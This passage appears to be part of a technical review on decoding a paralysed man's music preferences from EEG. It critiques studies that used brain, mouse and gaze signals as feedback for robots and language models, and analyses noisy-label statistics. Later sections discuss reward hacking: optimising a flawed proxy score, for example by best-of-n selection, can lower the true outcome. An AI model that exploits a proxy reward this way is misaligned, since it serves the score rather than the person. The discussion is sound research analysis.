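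Mistakes about who wrote a message have hurt people. In a case from 1995, a father was accused of sexual abuse in messages typed with two facilitators, and he lost contact with his son for six months. Testing showed that the son's correct answers depended on what the facilitators knew. Facilitated typing has also been used with a man whose doctors had believed for 23 years that he was vegetative. Brain imaging helped to show that he was conscious, but that didn't establish that he wrote the messages typed with a facilitator, and researchers disputed that he had.

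In newer versions of the method, the helper holds a letter board and doesn't touch the person. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, found no study that had adequately tested who wrote the messages. Supporters point to *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (2020), which found that users looked at letters before pointing to them, and argues that cues from the helper can't explain their speed and accuracy. This is some evidence that the users were choosing letters themselves. But the experiment did not hide information from the helper, so it is weaker evidence than a user correctly conveying something the helper didn't know.

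The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that advocates of these methods consider message-passing tests unethical and say the tests make people too anxious to succeed. Researchers should take the risk of anxiety seriously. But in a 1995 study on the *Controlled Studies* list, researchers ended sessions when participants seemed anxious and still found that the facilitators controlled the typing.

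An EEG system doesn't need anyone to hold the man's hand, but people still influence its output. Someone decides when he is alert enough to start, which recordings to throw away, and whether a surprising label is a mistake. If his wife is sure he hates the piano, she may find reasons to reject the trials in which he seems to enjoy it.

Researchers can apply the message-passing test directly to a yes-or-no interface. A computer plays the man a word through earphones, such as "violin", and a carer who hasn't heard it asks him separately whether it was "violin" and whether it was "tractor". An emotion decoder can't be tested as fully, because researchers can choose which word he hears but not what he feels. Hiding the choice of track from everyone else can show that the label depends on what he heard, but not whether he liked it.

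### A validation protocol

A careful test of an emotion decoder for the man could combine these methods as follows.

1. Before recording anything, the researchers write down what the decoder has to predict, how many trials they will run, which recordings they will reject and what score counts as success. For the two tracks, the prediction is which one he would choose to hear again. Someone outside the team keeps a copy.

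2. They look for any deliberate response he still has, using sensors near the eyes, sensitive switches and an active interface. They give him 20 questions with known answers, half of them "yes", in random order, and repeat the test on other days under a rule they have fixed in advance. If he can answer reliably, they ask him about the music directly and use his answers to check the decoder.

3. They test the decoder on locked-in people who can still use an eye tracker. These participants choose between tracks privately, without a helper who knows what the decoder predicted. The test uses people and tracks that were absent from the training data, and many of the tracks are ones that divide listeners. If the decoder fails here, there is little reason to try it on someone who can't correct it.

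4. In people who can press a switch, they check whether the tracks that the decoder ranks highly also work as rewards. The participants can choose silence too, so that the less unpleasant of two tracks doesn't count as one they like.

5. They fix the decoder's settings before testing it on the man. A computer chooses the order of the tracks and plays them through earphones, and nobody in the room knows which one he is hearing. Software rejects bad recordings by the rule from step 1. Some runs contain no sound at all, to catch labels that come from the equipment or the daily routine.

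6. His wife writes down her predictions before the test and seals them. The researchers also make predictions from the tracks' popularity and from his old playlists. They then compare all of these with his yes-or-no answers, or with choices he recorded earlier and the developers never saw. The most useful pairs are those on which the decoder and his wife disagree, because they show whether the EEG adds anything to her opinion.

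7. If he has no way to answer and left no earlier choices, they play 20 pairs of tracks on two different days and count how often the decoder picks the same winner. Fifteen or more matches would be better than chance. They also check its sign against several kinds of event, such as a loved one's voice and a procedure he is known to have hated. Passing both tests would make a reversed decoder less likely, but it could still be wrong about his taste in music.

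8. The decoder gives no label when he seems drowsy or the signal is poor. The researchers repeat the blinded tests every few months and after any major change in his health or medication. If it fails, they stop using it and discard the labels it has produced since it last passed.

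## What has EEG feedback added when used to train or steer AI systems?

A music player that learns from EEG could improve for reasons unrelated to the EEG, such as trying more tracks or starting with data on which music is popular. To find out what the EEG adds, researchers have to run the same system without it, and again with a fake signal in its place. Experiments that have used EEG to train or steer AI systems vary widely in which of these comparisons they include.

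### Error signals as rewards for robots

An early use of error-related potentials was in robotics, where they can serve as penalties when a robot makes a mistake. In reinforcement learning, the program that controls the robot, called an agent, tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. With a sparse reward, which is given only for finishing the task, the agent may move at random for a long time without earning anything. A dense reward gives feedback along the way, but an engineer has to design it.

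*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) first used a simulated observer, a program that checked whether each action was the best one available and gave feedback that was sometimes wrong. This helped the researchers find a learning method that could cope with feedback as unreliable as their EEG decoder's. They then used EEG from real people in navigation tasks, and the agent learned better than agents trained on sparse or rich rewards alone. This is good evidence that an agent can learn something from error signals. But the program could check each action only because navigation has a best next step, and nobody can write an equivalent program for the man's taste in music.

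Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting other objects. A decoder estimated the probability p that a stretch of EEG contained an error-related potential, and the agent received an extra reward of 1 − p times a weight. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of test runs with the EEG reward, compared with none with the sparse reward and 54% with a dense reward.

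However, nobody watched the simulated arm as it trained. The researchers replayed EEG from an older dataset, in which 12 people had watched a real robot. Those people had never seen this arm or its obstacles, so their EEG could not contain any preference about how close the arm should pass to the cereal box. Kim and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the EEG steered the arm toward paths that people prefer, such as ones that keep well clear of obstacles.

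The paper also doesn't explain how the software matched old recordings to new movements. If it replayed an error recording whenever the arm made a mistake, the software had already detected the mistake, and the decoder only reproduced that information with some errors added. If it replayed the recordings in order regardless of what the arm did, the reward couldn't teach the agent which movements were better, although random rewards can change how much an agent explores. Training the arm on shuffled recordings would show which explanation is right, but the researchers compared the EEG reward only with the sparse and dense ones.

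A few months later, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same dataset in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*. They changed the extra reward to 0.5 − p, which made it negative when an error was likely, and tried five weights.

| Weight on the EEG reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No EEG | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
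| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

The success rates varied widely, so small differences between weights mean little. The researchers credit small and moderate weights with reducing collisions, but the average number of collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2. At a weight of 0.5, the arm collided least but succeeded less often than without EEG. The researchers think putting this much weight on a noisy signal made the arm too cautious.

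In the earlier experiment, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The two reward formulas differ, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a developer would probably have to find a good one by trial and error. Trial and error is easy with a robot arm, because anyone can see whether the can reached the goal. It would be harder with the music player, because the man can't tell the developer which weight led to music he liked.

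### Adaptive touch in virtual reality

*Neuroadaptive Haptics* (Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues, 2025) used live EEG from the people whose experience the agent was adjusting. Participants wore a virtual reality headset, a glove and 64 electrodes, and picked up virtual objects. An object always turned red when they grasped it. Depending on the version, they also heard a sound, felt a vibration in the glove, or both. The agent had to find the version that felt most consistent with real life.

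Participants first picked up an object 140 times and rated each experience with a slider. The researchers used these ratings and the EEG recorded just after each grasp to train a decoder for each person. In one of the next two blocks, the agent learned from new ratings, and in the other it learned from the decoder's output without new ratings. The agent stopped once it had chosen the same version five times in a row. The researchers counted its choice as correct if that version had the highest average rating in the first block.

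The abstract of an early version of *Neuroadaptive Haptics* described the agent's performance with ratings and with EEG feedback as comparable. The published version (2025) is more cautious. Among the eight people included in the comparison, the agent found the correct one of four versions for three when it used ratings and for two when it used EEG. Picking at random would be right for two of the eight on average, and for three or more about a third of the time, so neither kind of feedback did clearly better than guessing.

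Since the agent did so poorly even with ratings, the experiment can't show how much the lack of ratings hurt the EEG version. Several runs ended after 25 to 30 choices, which the published paper suggests was too few. Ratings for two versions also rose over time, so the agent was learning from changing opinions.

The decoder reached 70% accuracy in cross-validation, much better than it did once the researchers connected it to the agent. That figure may be too high, because they appear to have selected the EEG features using all the trials, including those later used for testing. The decoder also had an easy cue, since a buzzing glove produces a brain response whether or not it feels realistic. If someone had rated vibration highly, a decoder that only recognised vibration could still have guided the agent to the right version. The EEG would then have indirectly recovered the person's earlier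 ratings, which don't exist for the man with the two tracks.

### Language models and readers' EEG

*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* proposed brain signals as feedback for language models but tested only decoders. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) trained a language model, using existing recordings of 12 people reading 140 positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative sentences from film reviews. They paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and counted the positive sentence as preferred.

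Their reward model was a version of Llama 3, an openly available language model, which they modified to score each sentence using its text and the EEG features for each word. They trained it with the same penalty as in the Bradley–Terry formula and tested it on held-out sentences. To check whether the EEG mattered, they also gave the model text alone, and text with random numbers in place of the EEG.

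| Input to the reward model | Accuracy with Llama-3-8B | Accuracy with Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Adding EEG to text improved results by 3.6 and 2.5 percentage points for the two models, and both gains were statistically significant. EEG beat noise by a larger margin, 7.5 points for the first model, but about half of that margin came from noise making the model worse than text alone. A better control than noise would be the same reader's EEG from a different sentence, which would have the general properties of real EEG but no information about the sentence being scored.

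Harada and Oseki didn't test EEG without text, so the results don't show whether EEG alone could identify the preferred sentence. The EEG features for each word also came from the time the reader spent looking at it, so they might reflect how the person read the sentence, such as which words the reader skipped, as well as their reaction to it.

The labels are a bigger problem, because they described the sentiment of the sentence rather than what the reader liked. A reader who enjoyed a harsh review more than a favourable one would still count as preferring the favourable one. The readers' task was to judge sentiment, so the EEG may show only that they recognised praise.

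The researchers then used the reward model's choices to train GPT-2-large, an older and much smaller language model, to write positive film reviews. They trained separate copies on the same 506 pairs, with labels from human ratings, from the text-only reward model, or from the model that also received EEG. The copy trained with EEG did about as well as the others or slightly better. But if the 3.6-point gain also applied to these pairs, the EEG corrected only about 18 more labels than it made wrong, and a small difference between two trained language models is hard to attribute to 18 labels.

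The training made the model more positive. Given the start of a sentence complaining about a 77-minute film, it replied "Absolutely!" and praised what it was describing. It had learned to praise films, which a reader who disliked the film would not want.

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* recorded EEG from 21 participants who compared pairs of answers from models that respond to both images and text. The EEG contained some information about which answer they preferred, and it matched their labels better than it matched an AI's labels. This is encouraging because it suggests that the EEG reflected the participants' own judgments rather than only the general quality of the answers.

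Adding the EEG to existing reward models did not improve them, although real EEG did better than noise. A signal can contain real information and still be too weak to change many decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text model gives answer A an 80% chance of being preferred, while an EEG decoder that is right 60% of the time predicts B. If their errors are independent, the odds for A fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, and A is still the better guess. The EEG would change the decision only if the text model gave A less than a 60% chance. It would therefore be most useful for near-ties, but people's reactions to the two answers are likely to differ least in those cases.

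### The brain–LLM interface

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for people with speech or motor impairments, such as those caused by ALS, but tested on ten healthy people with an average age of 21.5. The participants wore 64-channel caps and judged 130 computer-generated images each. For each image, they read a prompt for five seconds, saw the prompt and image together for three, pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied, and then rated the image again. The researchers released the recordings as the Brain–LLM Interface Dataset.

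The best decoder, a pretrained EEG model called LaBraM, distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied viewers with 80.7% accuracy, and a much simpler classifier reached 77.9%. These are high figures for EEG, but the researchers had discarded every trial in which a participant's two ratings disagreed, because they expected mixed feelings to produce a weak signal. Discarding those trials is sensible when training a decoder, but it makes the test easier than real use, because a patient who can't rate images can't identify which reactions were mixed. If a quarter of a person's reactions were too mixed to decode and the decoder performed at chance on those, its overall accuracy would drop to 73%.

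Zhang and colleagues used EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press for the decoder, to avoid signals from the hand movement. In their checks, accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas reduced accuracy less than removing those over other areas. So the decoder probably wasn't detecting preparation to press the button.

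The button press still gave the system information it wouldn't get from a paralysed person, because it marked when the participant had reached a decision. Its timing could also have helped the decoder. Suppose the image disappears after three seconds, and people take half a second to press for images they like but two seconds for images they don't. The two-second window after the press would then show the image throughout for liked images, but would partly cover a blank screen or the rating display for disliked ones. A decoder could do well by detecting whether an image was visible. Starting the window when the image appears would remove this cue, and that time is always available to the software.

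The signal may also have come from eye movements or facial muscles. Removing the frontal electrodes reduced accuracy most, to 75.9%, and the researchers take this as evidence that the decoder used activity from brain areas involved in judgment. But frontal electrodes also pick up eye movements and frowns. One prompt required seven ice cubes and three coins, and a viewer checking for them might look around a faulty picture differently from a correct one. The researchers recorded eye movements through separate channels but left those channels out of the analysis. Training a decoder on them alone could test this explanation.

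To improve images, the system shows the viewer a picture and decodes their satisfaction. If the decoder gives satisfaction a probability of at least 50%, the system keeps the picture. Otherwise, a language model that can see images compares the picture with the original prompt, looks for defects and rewrites the prompt. The image generator then tries again, up to five times. Five people rated the results for each of seven generators, including these four:

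| Image generator | Satisfactory first images | Satisfactory final images | Average rating out of 5, first and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 2.56, 3.08 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 3.31, 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 3.67, 4.16 |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% | 4.13, 4.23 |

The improvement is large, but Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones, not with images from a system that always rewrote the prompt or rewrote it at random. This matters because the EEG didn't identify what was wrong with a picture. The language model found the defects, and it could have done so without EEG. The researchers attribute the gains solely to EEG-guided refinement because they did not retrain the language model, but a language model can correct a picture without retraining. They also argue that steady improvement over successive rounds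 shows that the EEG was guiding the process, but the images would also improve steadily if every rewrite helped a little.

The success rates give another reason to doubt that the EEG was responsible. For Doubao-seedream-4-0, 42% of first images were unsatisfactory. If the decoder was wrong equally often about good and bad images, it would have accepted about 19% of the bad ones without a rewrite, or 8% of all images. Even if every rewrite had worked, at most 92% of final images could have been satisfactory, but the reported figure is 95%. With only five raters, the difference could be chance. It could also mean that the decoder leaned toward "unsatisfied", which would make the system closer to one that always rewrites. The paper's supplement also reports success rates of only 70% to 75% for the best generators on these prompts, which adds to the uncertainty.

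*Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) shows the value of comparing EEG feedback with a sham. Twenty-two sighted people searched a virtual desk through a simulation of the coarse vision a visual prosthesis provides. After each training trial, they saw feedback based either on an EEG measure of engagement or on identical-looking fake values. The real feedback did not reliably improve accuracy, speed or workload compared with the fake feedback. The feedback went to the participants rather than to an AI system, but the image experiment could use the same kind of control. The system could run once with each viewer's own EEG and once with decisions copied from someone else's session, so that both runs involved a similar number of rewrites.

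### Mouse, gaze and blood flow

People also reveal preferences through movements that are much cheaper to record than EEG. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) collected mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 online workers who were talking to language models. In 695 comparisons, the workers said which of two answers they preferred. Reward models that used only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time. Adding mouse and gaze information raised this to 64%, partly because people tend to spend longer on an answer they like and read further into it.

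Some of the gain may come from the researchers using all the data, including the test comparisons, to pick their 50 best features. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Mouse data seemed to matter more than gaze data, especially for long answers that people had to scroll through.

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

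| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting users' choices | Improvement in the language models' score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Users' own choices | | 0.11 |

The most accurate predictions did not produce the best language models. The researchers suspect that the reward model fitted noise in the gaze data, which hurt the language models' longer answers. Surprisingly, predictions from mouse movements also produced better results than the users' actual choices. A difference in training methods may explain this. Training on predictions gave more weight to those the reward model was confident about, while the users' choices had no confidence scores and required a different method. The result therefore isn't evidence that mouse movements reveal what people want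 better than asking them does.

The 6-to-9-point gain from mouse and gaze is larger than the gain Harada and Oseki got from EEG, but the figures aren't directly comparable because one study predicted people's choices and the other predicted sentiment. For healthy users, an EEG cap would be worth wearing only if it added information that mouse movements don't provide, but the paralysed man can use neither a mouse nor an eye tracker.

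Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) tracks blood flow with infrared light and needs no movement from the person. It was also used in the retracted 2017 study of locked-in patients. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used it to record 25 people as they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two games, *Lunar Lander* and *Flappy Bird*. In the watching task, the software sometimes switched the agent from good actions to bad ones. The researchers then tried to estimate the agent's performance from the blood flow.

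They report an average F1 score of 67% for separating good performance from bad, and 46% for three levels. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds. The 67% is hard to judge because its meaning depends on which classes it covers. If F1 is calculated only for bad performance and half the examples are bad, a classifier that always answers "bad" also scores 67%. The score would be more impressive if it averaged the F1 for both classes.

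The fNIRS signal lags behind brain activity by five to seven seconds, which is too slow for judging a robot's individual movements but would matter little for a three-minute track. Santaniello and colleagues haven't yet used the signal to train an agent. Their labels also describe how well the agent played, and a crashing lander looks different from one that lands safely. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting the brain's response to a crash, even in a viewer who didn't care about the game.

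### Without a button press or text

A system for someone who can't respond must work without the help that healthy volunteers gave in these experiments, during both calibration and everyday use.

| Experiment | Source of the labels | What the system also needs during use |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Kim and colleagues) | Robot mistakes in an older experiment | A visible mistake at a known time |
| Virtual touch (Gehrke and colleagues) | The user's own ratings | A hand movement to grasp the object |
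| Film reviews (Harada and Oseki) | The sentiment of each sentence | The text, and eye tracking to match EEG to words |
| Brain–LLM interface (Zhang and colleagues) | The viewer's button presses | Another press to time the EEG window |
| Mouse and gaze (Chang and colleagues) | The user's own choices | Hand or eye movement |
| fNIRS (Santaniello and colleagues) | The agent's performance | Several seconds of recording |

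Error-related potentials have the best chance of carrying over to people who cannot speak. When researchers make a robot go wrong on purpose, they know what the mistake was and when it happened, so the person watching doesn't have to press anything. If the man could ask for Tool through an active interface, the system could sometimes play the piano piece instead and record his EEG response. He would have to agree to this beforehand, and too many deliberate mistakes might make him stop trusting the interface. The resulting decoder would still detect misunderstood requests rather than music he dislikes.

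The film-review result depends heavily on text. The reward model was right 79% of the time without EEG, and nobody knows how accurate it would be with EEG alone. Harada and Oseki used a public dataset, so other researchers could test this without recording anyone new. For a patient who listens instead of reading, the software could match the EEG to the timing of the spoken words, although a decoder trained on reading might not work for speech.

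The brain–LLM interface could do without its button press more easily, because its software already has the time at which each image appears. Calibration would be harder to replace, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder's performance is still limited without data from the person who will use it. For a more realistic test, researchers could use their dataset to train a decoder on nine participants and test it on the tenth, starting the EEG window when the image appears and keeping the trials with inconsistent ratings. They would use the tenth person's button presses only to score the decoder, which would receive from that person only data that a paralysed viewer could also provide.

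## How much can a learning system gain from unreliable labels?

A music player can still learn something about a listener's preferences from a decoder that is often wrong, by combining many labels. How many it needs depends on how often the decoder is wrong and whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes cancel out over many labels, but if the decoder regularly confuses excitement with enjoyment, more labels only reinforce the player's choice of the wrong track.

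### Random mistakes

Information theory measures the value of a label in bits. A perfectly reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers is worth one bit. If a label is right with probability p, whichever track the man prefers, it is worth

$$I = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after the label arrives. At 50% accuracy, H(p) is 1 and the label is worth nothing.

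The simplest way to use weak labels is to play the same two tracks many times and go with the majority.

| Accuracy of one label | Information per label | Labels needed for a 95% reliable majority | Time at ten labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 bits | About 65 | 6.5 days |
| 66% | 0.08 bits | About 25 | 2.5 days |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 7 | Less than a day |

The value of a weak label grows roughly with the square of the difference between its accuracy and chance, which is 50%. A 66% decoder is 16 points above chance and a 60% decoder is 10 points above, so each label from the better decoder is about two and a half times as useful. Improving a decoder's accuracy by a few points can therefore save days of recording.

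The middle row matches the emotion score of one of the two successful patients in the study by Pan and colleagues. Trials in that study took about a minute each, with ten a day. At that pace, one reliable comparison between rock and piano would take two and a half days. Ranking ten tracks can take 22 comparisons even with the most efficient method. That would take nearly eight weeks, with only about a one-in-three chance that all 22 were right.

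The player could stop as soon as one track led by five labels. At 66% accuracy, this rule takes about 15 trials on average instead of 25 and picks the right track slightly more than 96% of the time.

All these figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but a loose electrode or a bad night can affect a whole day's trials. With a correlation of just 0.1 between the decoder's mistakes, 25 trials are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and the majority vote is right about 82% of the time. Even thousands of trials would raise this only to about 86%. If the shared cause lasts a day, it helps to work on several pairs at once and play each pair twice a day for two weeks.

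The man's reaction may also fade as he hears the same tracks again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy starts at 66% and its lead over chance shrinks by a tenth with each repeat. A majority vote over 25 trials would then be right only about 73% of the time. A reward model can avoid some of this repetition by learning from different pairs that share features, such as tempo or instrument.

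### A mistake that repetition makes worse

Now suppose that the decoded score mixes valence v with arousal a, so that on average

$$s = v + \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

The man would rather hear the piano. He finds it pleasant and calming (v = 2, a = 1), and the rock track less pleasant but much more arousing (v = 1, a = 4). With these invented values, the piano scores 2.5 on average and the rock track scores 3.

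If random error in the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2, a single comparison favours the rock track 60% of the time. The average of 25 comparisons favours it 89% of the time, and the average of 100 favours it more than 99% of the time, so after ten days the player would almost certainly choose the wrong track.

A decoder could easily learn a mixture of pleasantness and arousal. Healthy volunteers rated Pan and colleagues' laughing clips as more pleasant than the crying clips, but also somewhat more arousing (5.2 against 4.3). The difference in pleasantness was much larger, but a decoder learns whichever difference shows up most clearly in the EEG. Training on peaceful, happy, sad and fearful music would help, because it includes both calm and arousing examples of pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

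### Searching for the highest score

A simple way to search a large catalogue is best-of-n selection, in which the player scores n tracks and plays the highest-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if the man's enjoyment of tracks follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, even a perfect score can gain only σ times m_n on average, where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. m_n grows slowly with n and never exceeds √(2 log n).

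For an imperfect score with a correlation of ρ with enjoyment,

$$\text{expected true gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

If the highest-scoring track is three standard deviations above average on the score, its expected enjoyment is only 3ρ standard deviations above average, where ρ is the correlation between score and enjoyment. Personnel researchers have long used this relationship to judge selection tests. In *A new coefficient*, Brogden (1949) describes the correlation as a direct index of how efficiently a test selects, provided the test and the outcome have similar distributions and a straight-line relationship.

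Suppose a decoder's score is valence (enjoyment) plus twice arousal, and that the two vary equally from track to track and are uncorrelated in healthy volunteers. For them, the score has a correlation of 0.45 with enjoyment and puts two random tracks in the right order 65% of the time, close to the patient's 66%. The patient, however, tends to dislike arousing music, with a correlation of −0.6 between arousal and enjoyment, so for him the score has a correlation of −0.12 with enjoyment.

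| Tracks searched | Gain with a perfect score | Gain for volunteers | Gain for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | −0.40 |

Gains are measured in standard deviations of enjoyment. For the volunteers, choosing from 1,000 tracks gains slightly less than choosing from ten with a perfect score. The track the player picks for them is also 2.9 standard deviations more arousing than average, so their playlist would become very lively. The man would enjoy a random track more, and his result gets worse as the catalogue grows, which tests on the volunteers would not reveal.

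Random error alone would not have this effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) works through the case in which a score equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves and the noise has three times the variance of the reward, a track that scores four points above average is, on average, one point better than average. A higher score still means a better track on average. In the paper's experiments, the true reward sometimes fell as optimisation continued, so some other kind of error must have been involved.

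*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that are related to the goal. In the bell-curve case, selecting harder still improves the true outcome as long as the goal has a higher variance than the error. For the man, the arousal part of the score has four times the variance of his enjoyment, so that guarantee doesn't apply.

Experiments with language models show similar problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained reward models on labels from a known "true" reward, then used them to pick the best of n responses. Picking from too many responses lowered the true reward, and this loss was more pronounced with 25% label noise or with less training data. In some cases the true reward fell from the start as n increased.

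How far a system should search therefore depends on how many labels it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this. With M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where K measures how far the system's choices move from those it would make without the reward model. For best-of-n selection, K is about log n − 1. Once K passes log M, further searching adds risk without adding much benefit, so the number of tracks searched should grow no faster than roughly in proportion to the number of labels. A player with 100 labels has little reason to search millions of tracks.

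They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons. In one version, 33.6% of the labels were wrong, close to the 34% error rate of a decoder that is 66% accurate, and the pattern still held, though the fit was slightly looser. But those mistakes fell mostly on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and a decoder's mistakes might not. The rule also implies steeply diminishing returns. If the gain grew exactly as √log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

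A good correlation on test clips is also weak evidence about music unlike those clips. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that a correlation measured on reference data places no constraint on cases missing from that data. It proposes considering many possible true rewards that fit the measured correlation and choosing the behaviour with the best worst-case result across those rewards. For the man, the player would probably stay close to music he is already known to like, which is safe but gives it little information about anything new.

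### Correcting for a known error rate

When mistakes are random and the player knows how often they happen, it can correct for them. Suppose that the decoder picks the rock track in a share s of trials and is wrong in a share ε. The man's own probability of choosing rock is then

$$q = \frac{s - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

If the decoder picks rock in 60% of trials and is wrong 34% of the time, the man would choose rock 81% of the time. That figure falls to 67% if the decoder is wrong 20% of the time, and rises to 100% if it is wrong 40% of the time. The same recordings could therefore come from a man who mildly prefers rock or from one who would never choose the piano. He prefers rock in either case, but how often the player should play the piano depends on how strong that preference is.

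Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this correction into training. Let L(A, B) be the usual Bradley–Terry penalty when the label prefers track A to track B. They replace it with

$$\hat{L}(A, B) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A, B) - \varepsilon\,L(B, A)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

If the better track already scores two points higher, the ordinary penalty is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a wrong one. With an error rate of 34%, the corrected penalties are −2.00 and 4.25. Since 66% of labels are correct, the weighted average of the corrected penalties is 0.13, the same as the ordinary penalty for a correct label.

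The corrected penalties vary more from label to label, so training needs more labels to average them out. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many, where ε is the error rate. That is about ten times as many at an error rate of 34% and 25 times at 40%. If 100 correct choices were enough to learn the man's taste, the player would need nearly 1,000 labels from a decoder that is right 66% of the time. Collecting them at ten a day would take more than three months.

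With enough data, correcting for wrong labels works well. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a language model to write positive film reviews, using comparisons with 40% of the labels reversed at random. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 out of 1, while the corrected version reached 0.99, as high as with correct labels. But they had 10,000 comparisons, which would take the man almost three years to supply.

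They also knew the error rate, because they had created the errors. On a real dataset of human preferences, they tried rates from 10% to 40% and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out human choices. The man has no such choices, so his test labels would come from the same decoder as his training labels.

Repeated trials offer a partial way around this. If a decoder's mistakes are independent and it labels the same pair twice, the two labels agree in a share a = p² + (1 − p)² of cases. Solving for accuracy gives

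$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}\right)$$

If a decoder is right 66% of the time, its labels agree only 55% of the time. Telling 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 400 repeated pairs, or 80 days of recording. The method also fails when mistakes follow a pattern. A decoder that always picks the louder track gives the same answer every time, so the formula would give it a perfect score. Agreement would also be the same for a decoder that is wrong 66% of the time as for one that is right 66% of the time, which is a problem with any signal the man can't confirm.

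Correcting for an overall error rate doesn't correct for a pattern in the mistakes. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated labels whose chance of being reversed depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as errors in EEG labels might depend on arousal. They measured the angle between the learned feature weights and the true ones. It was about 34 degrees both with ordinary training and with the overall correction, compared with about 9 degrees when the labels were correct.

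Their own method gives each comparison a reliability weight. A weight of 1 means full trust, 0.5 means the label is ignored, and 0 means it is reversed. The method lowers the weight when the model's prediction strongly contradicts a label. In the simulations with patterned mistakes, this reduced the angle only to about 32 degrees, because a model trained on biased labels is bad at detecting which ones are biased.

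The method did much better when the mistakes were random. With 30% of about 20,000 language-model comparisons reversed, a judge preferred its answers 55% of the time over those of a model trained on correct labels. The figure for ordinary DPO was 35%. The method was not given the error rate, but it could learn from the text which labels looked wrong, and most labels were correct.

A system can't be sure whether a single label has been reversed, even if it knows the person's true scores exactly. Luo and colleagues consider such a system when the label is as likely to have been reversed as not. If the scores for the two options differ by one point, the system will judge wrongly at least 27% of the time. If they differ by three points, the minimum falls to about 5%. Mistakes are therefore hardest to spot when the person likes the two options almost equally.

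A more flexible correction uses a different error rate for each comparison. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives no weight to a label with a 50% chance of being flipped, and can reverse a label if the chance is higher. If the decoder usually failed when the man tensed his jaw, the player could discount or reverse those labels, but it would still need some of his own answers to detect that pattern.

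### Evidence instead of reward

Kim and colleagues trained a robot arm to maximise a reward that directly included the decoder's output. Most of their decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time, and training ran for 150,000 steps, so random mistakes had many chances to cancel out. But this kind of reward does not distinguish between an action that a person likes and one that merely produces the right EEG.

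Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating human feedback as evidence about the reward. Their system starts with a range of possible rewards and uses an observation model, which states how likely each response would be if a given reward were the true one. After observing a response x, it updates its belief about the reward r with Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid x) \propto P(x \mid r)\,P(r)$$

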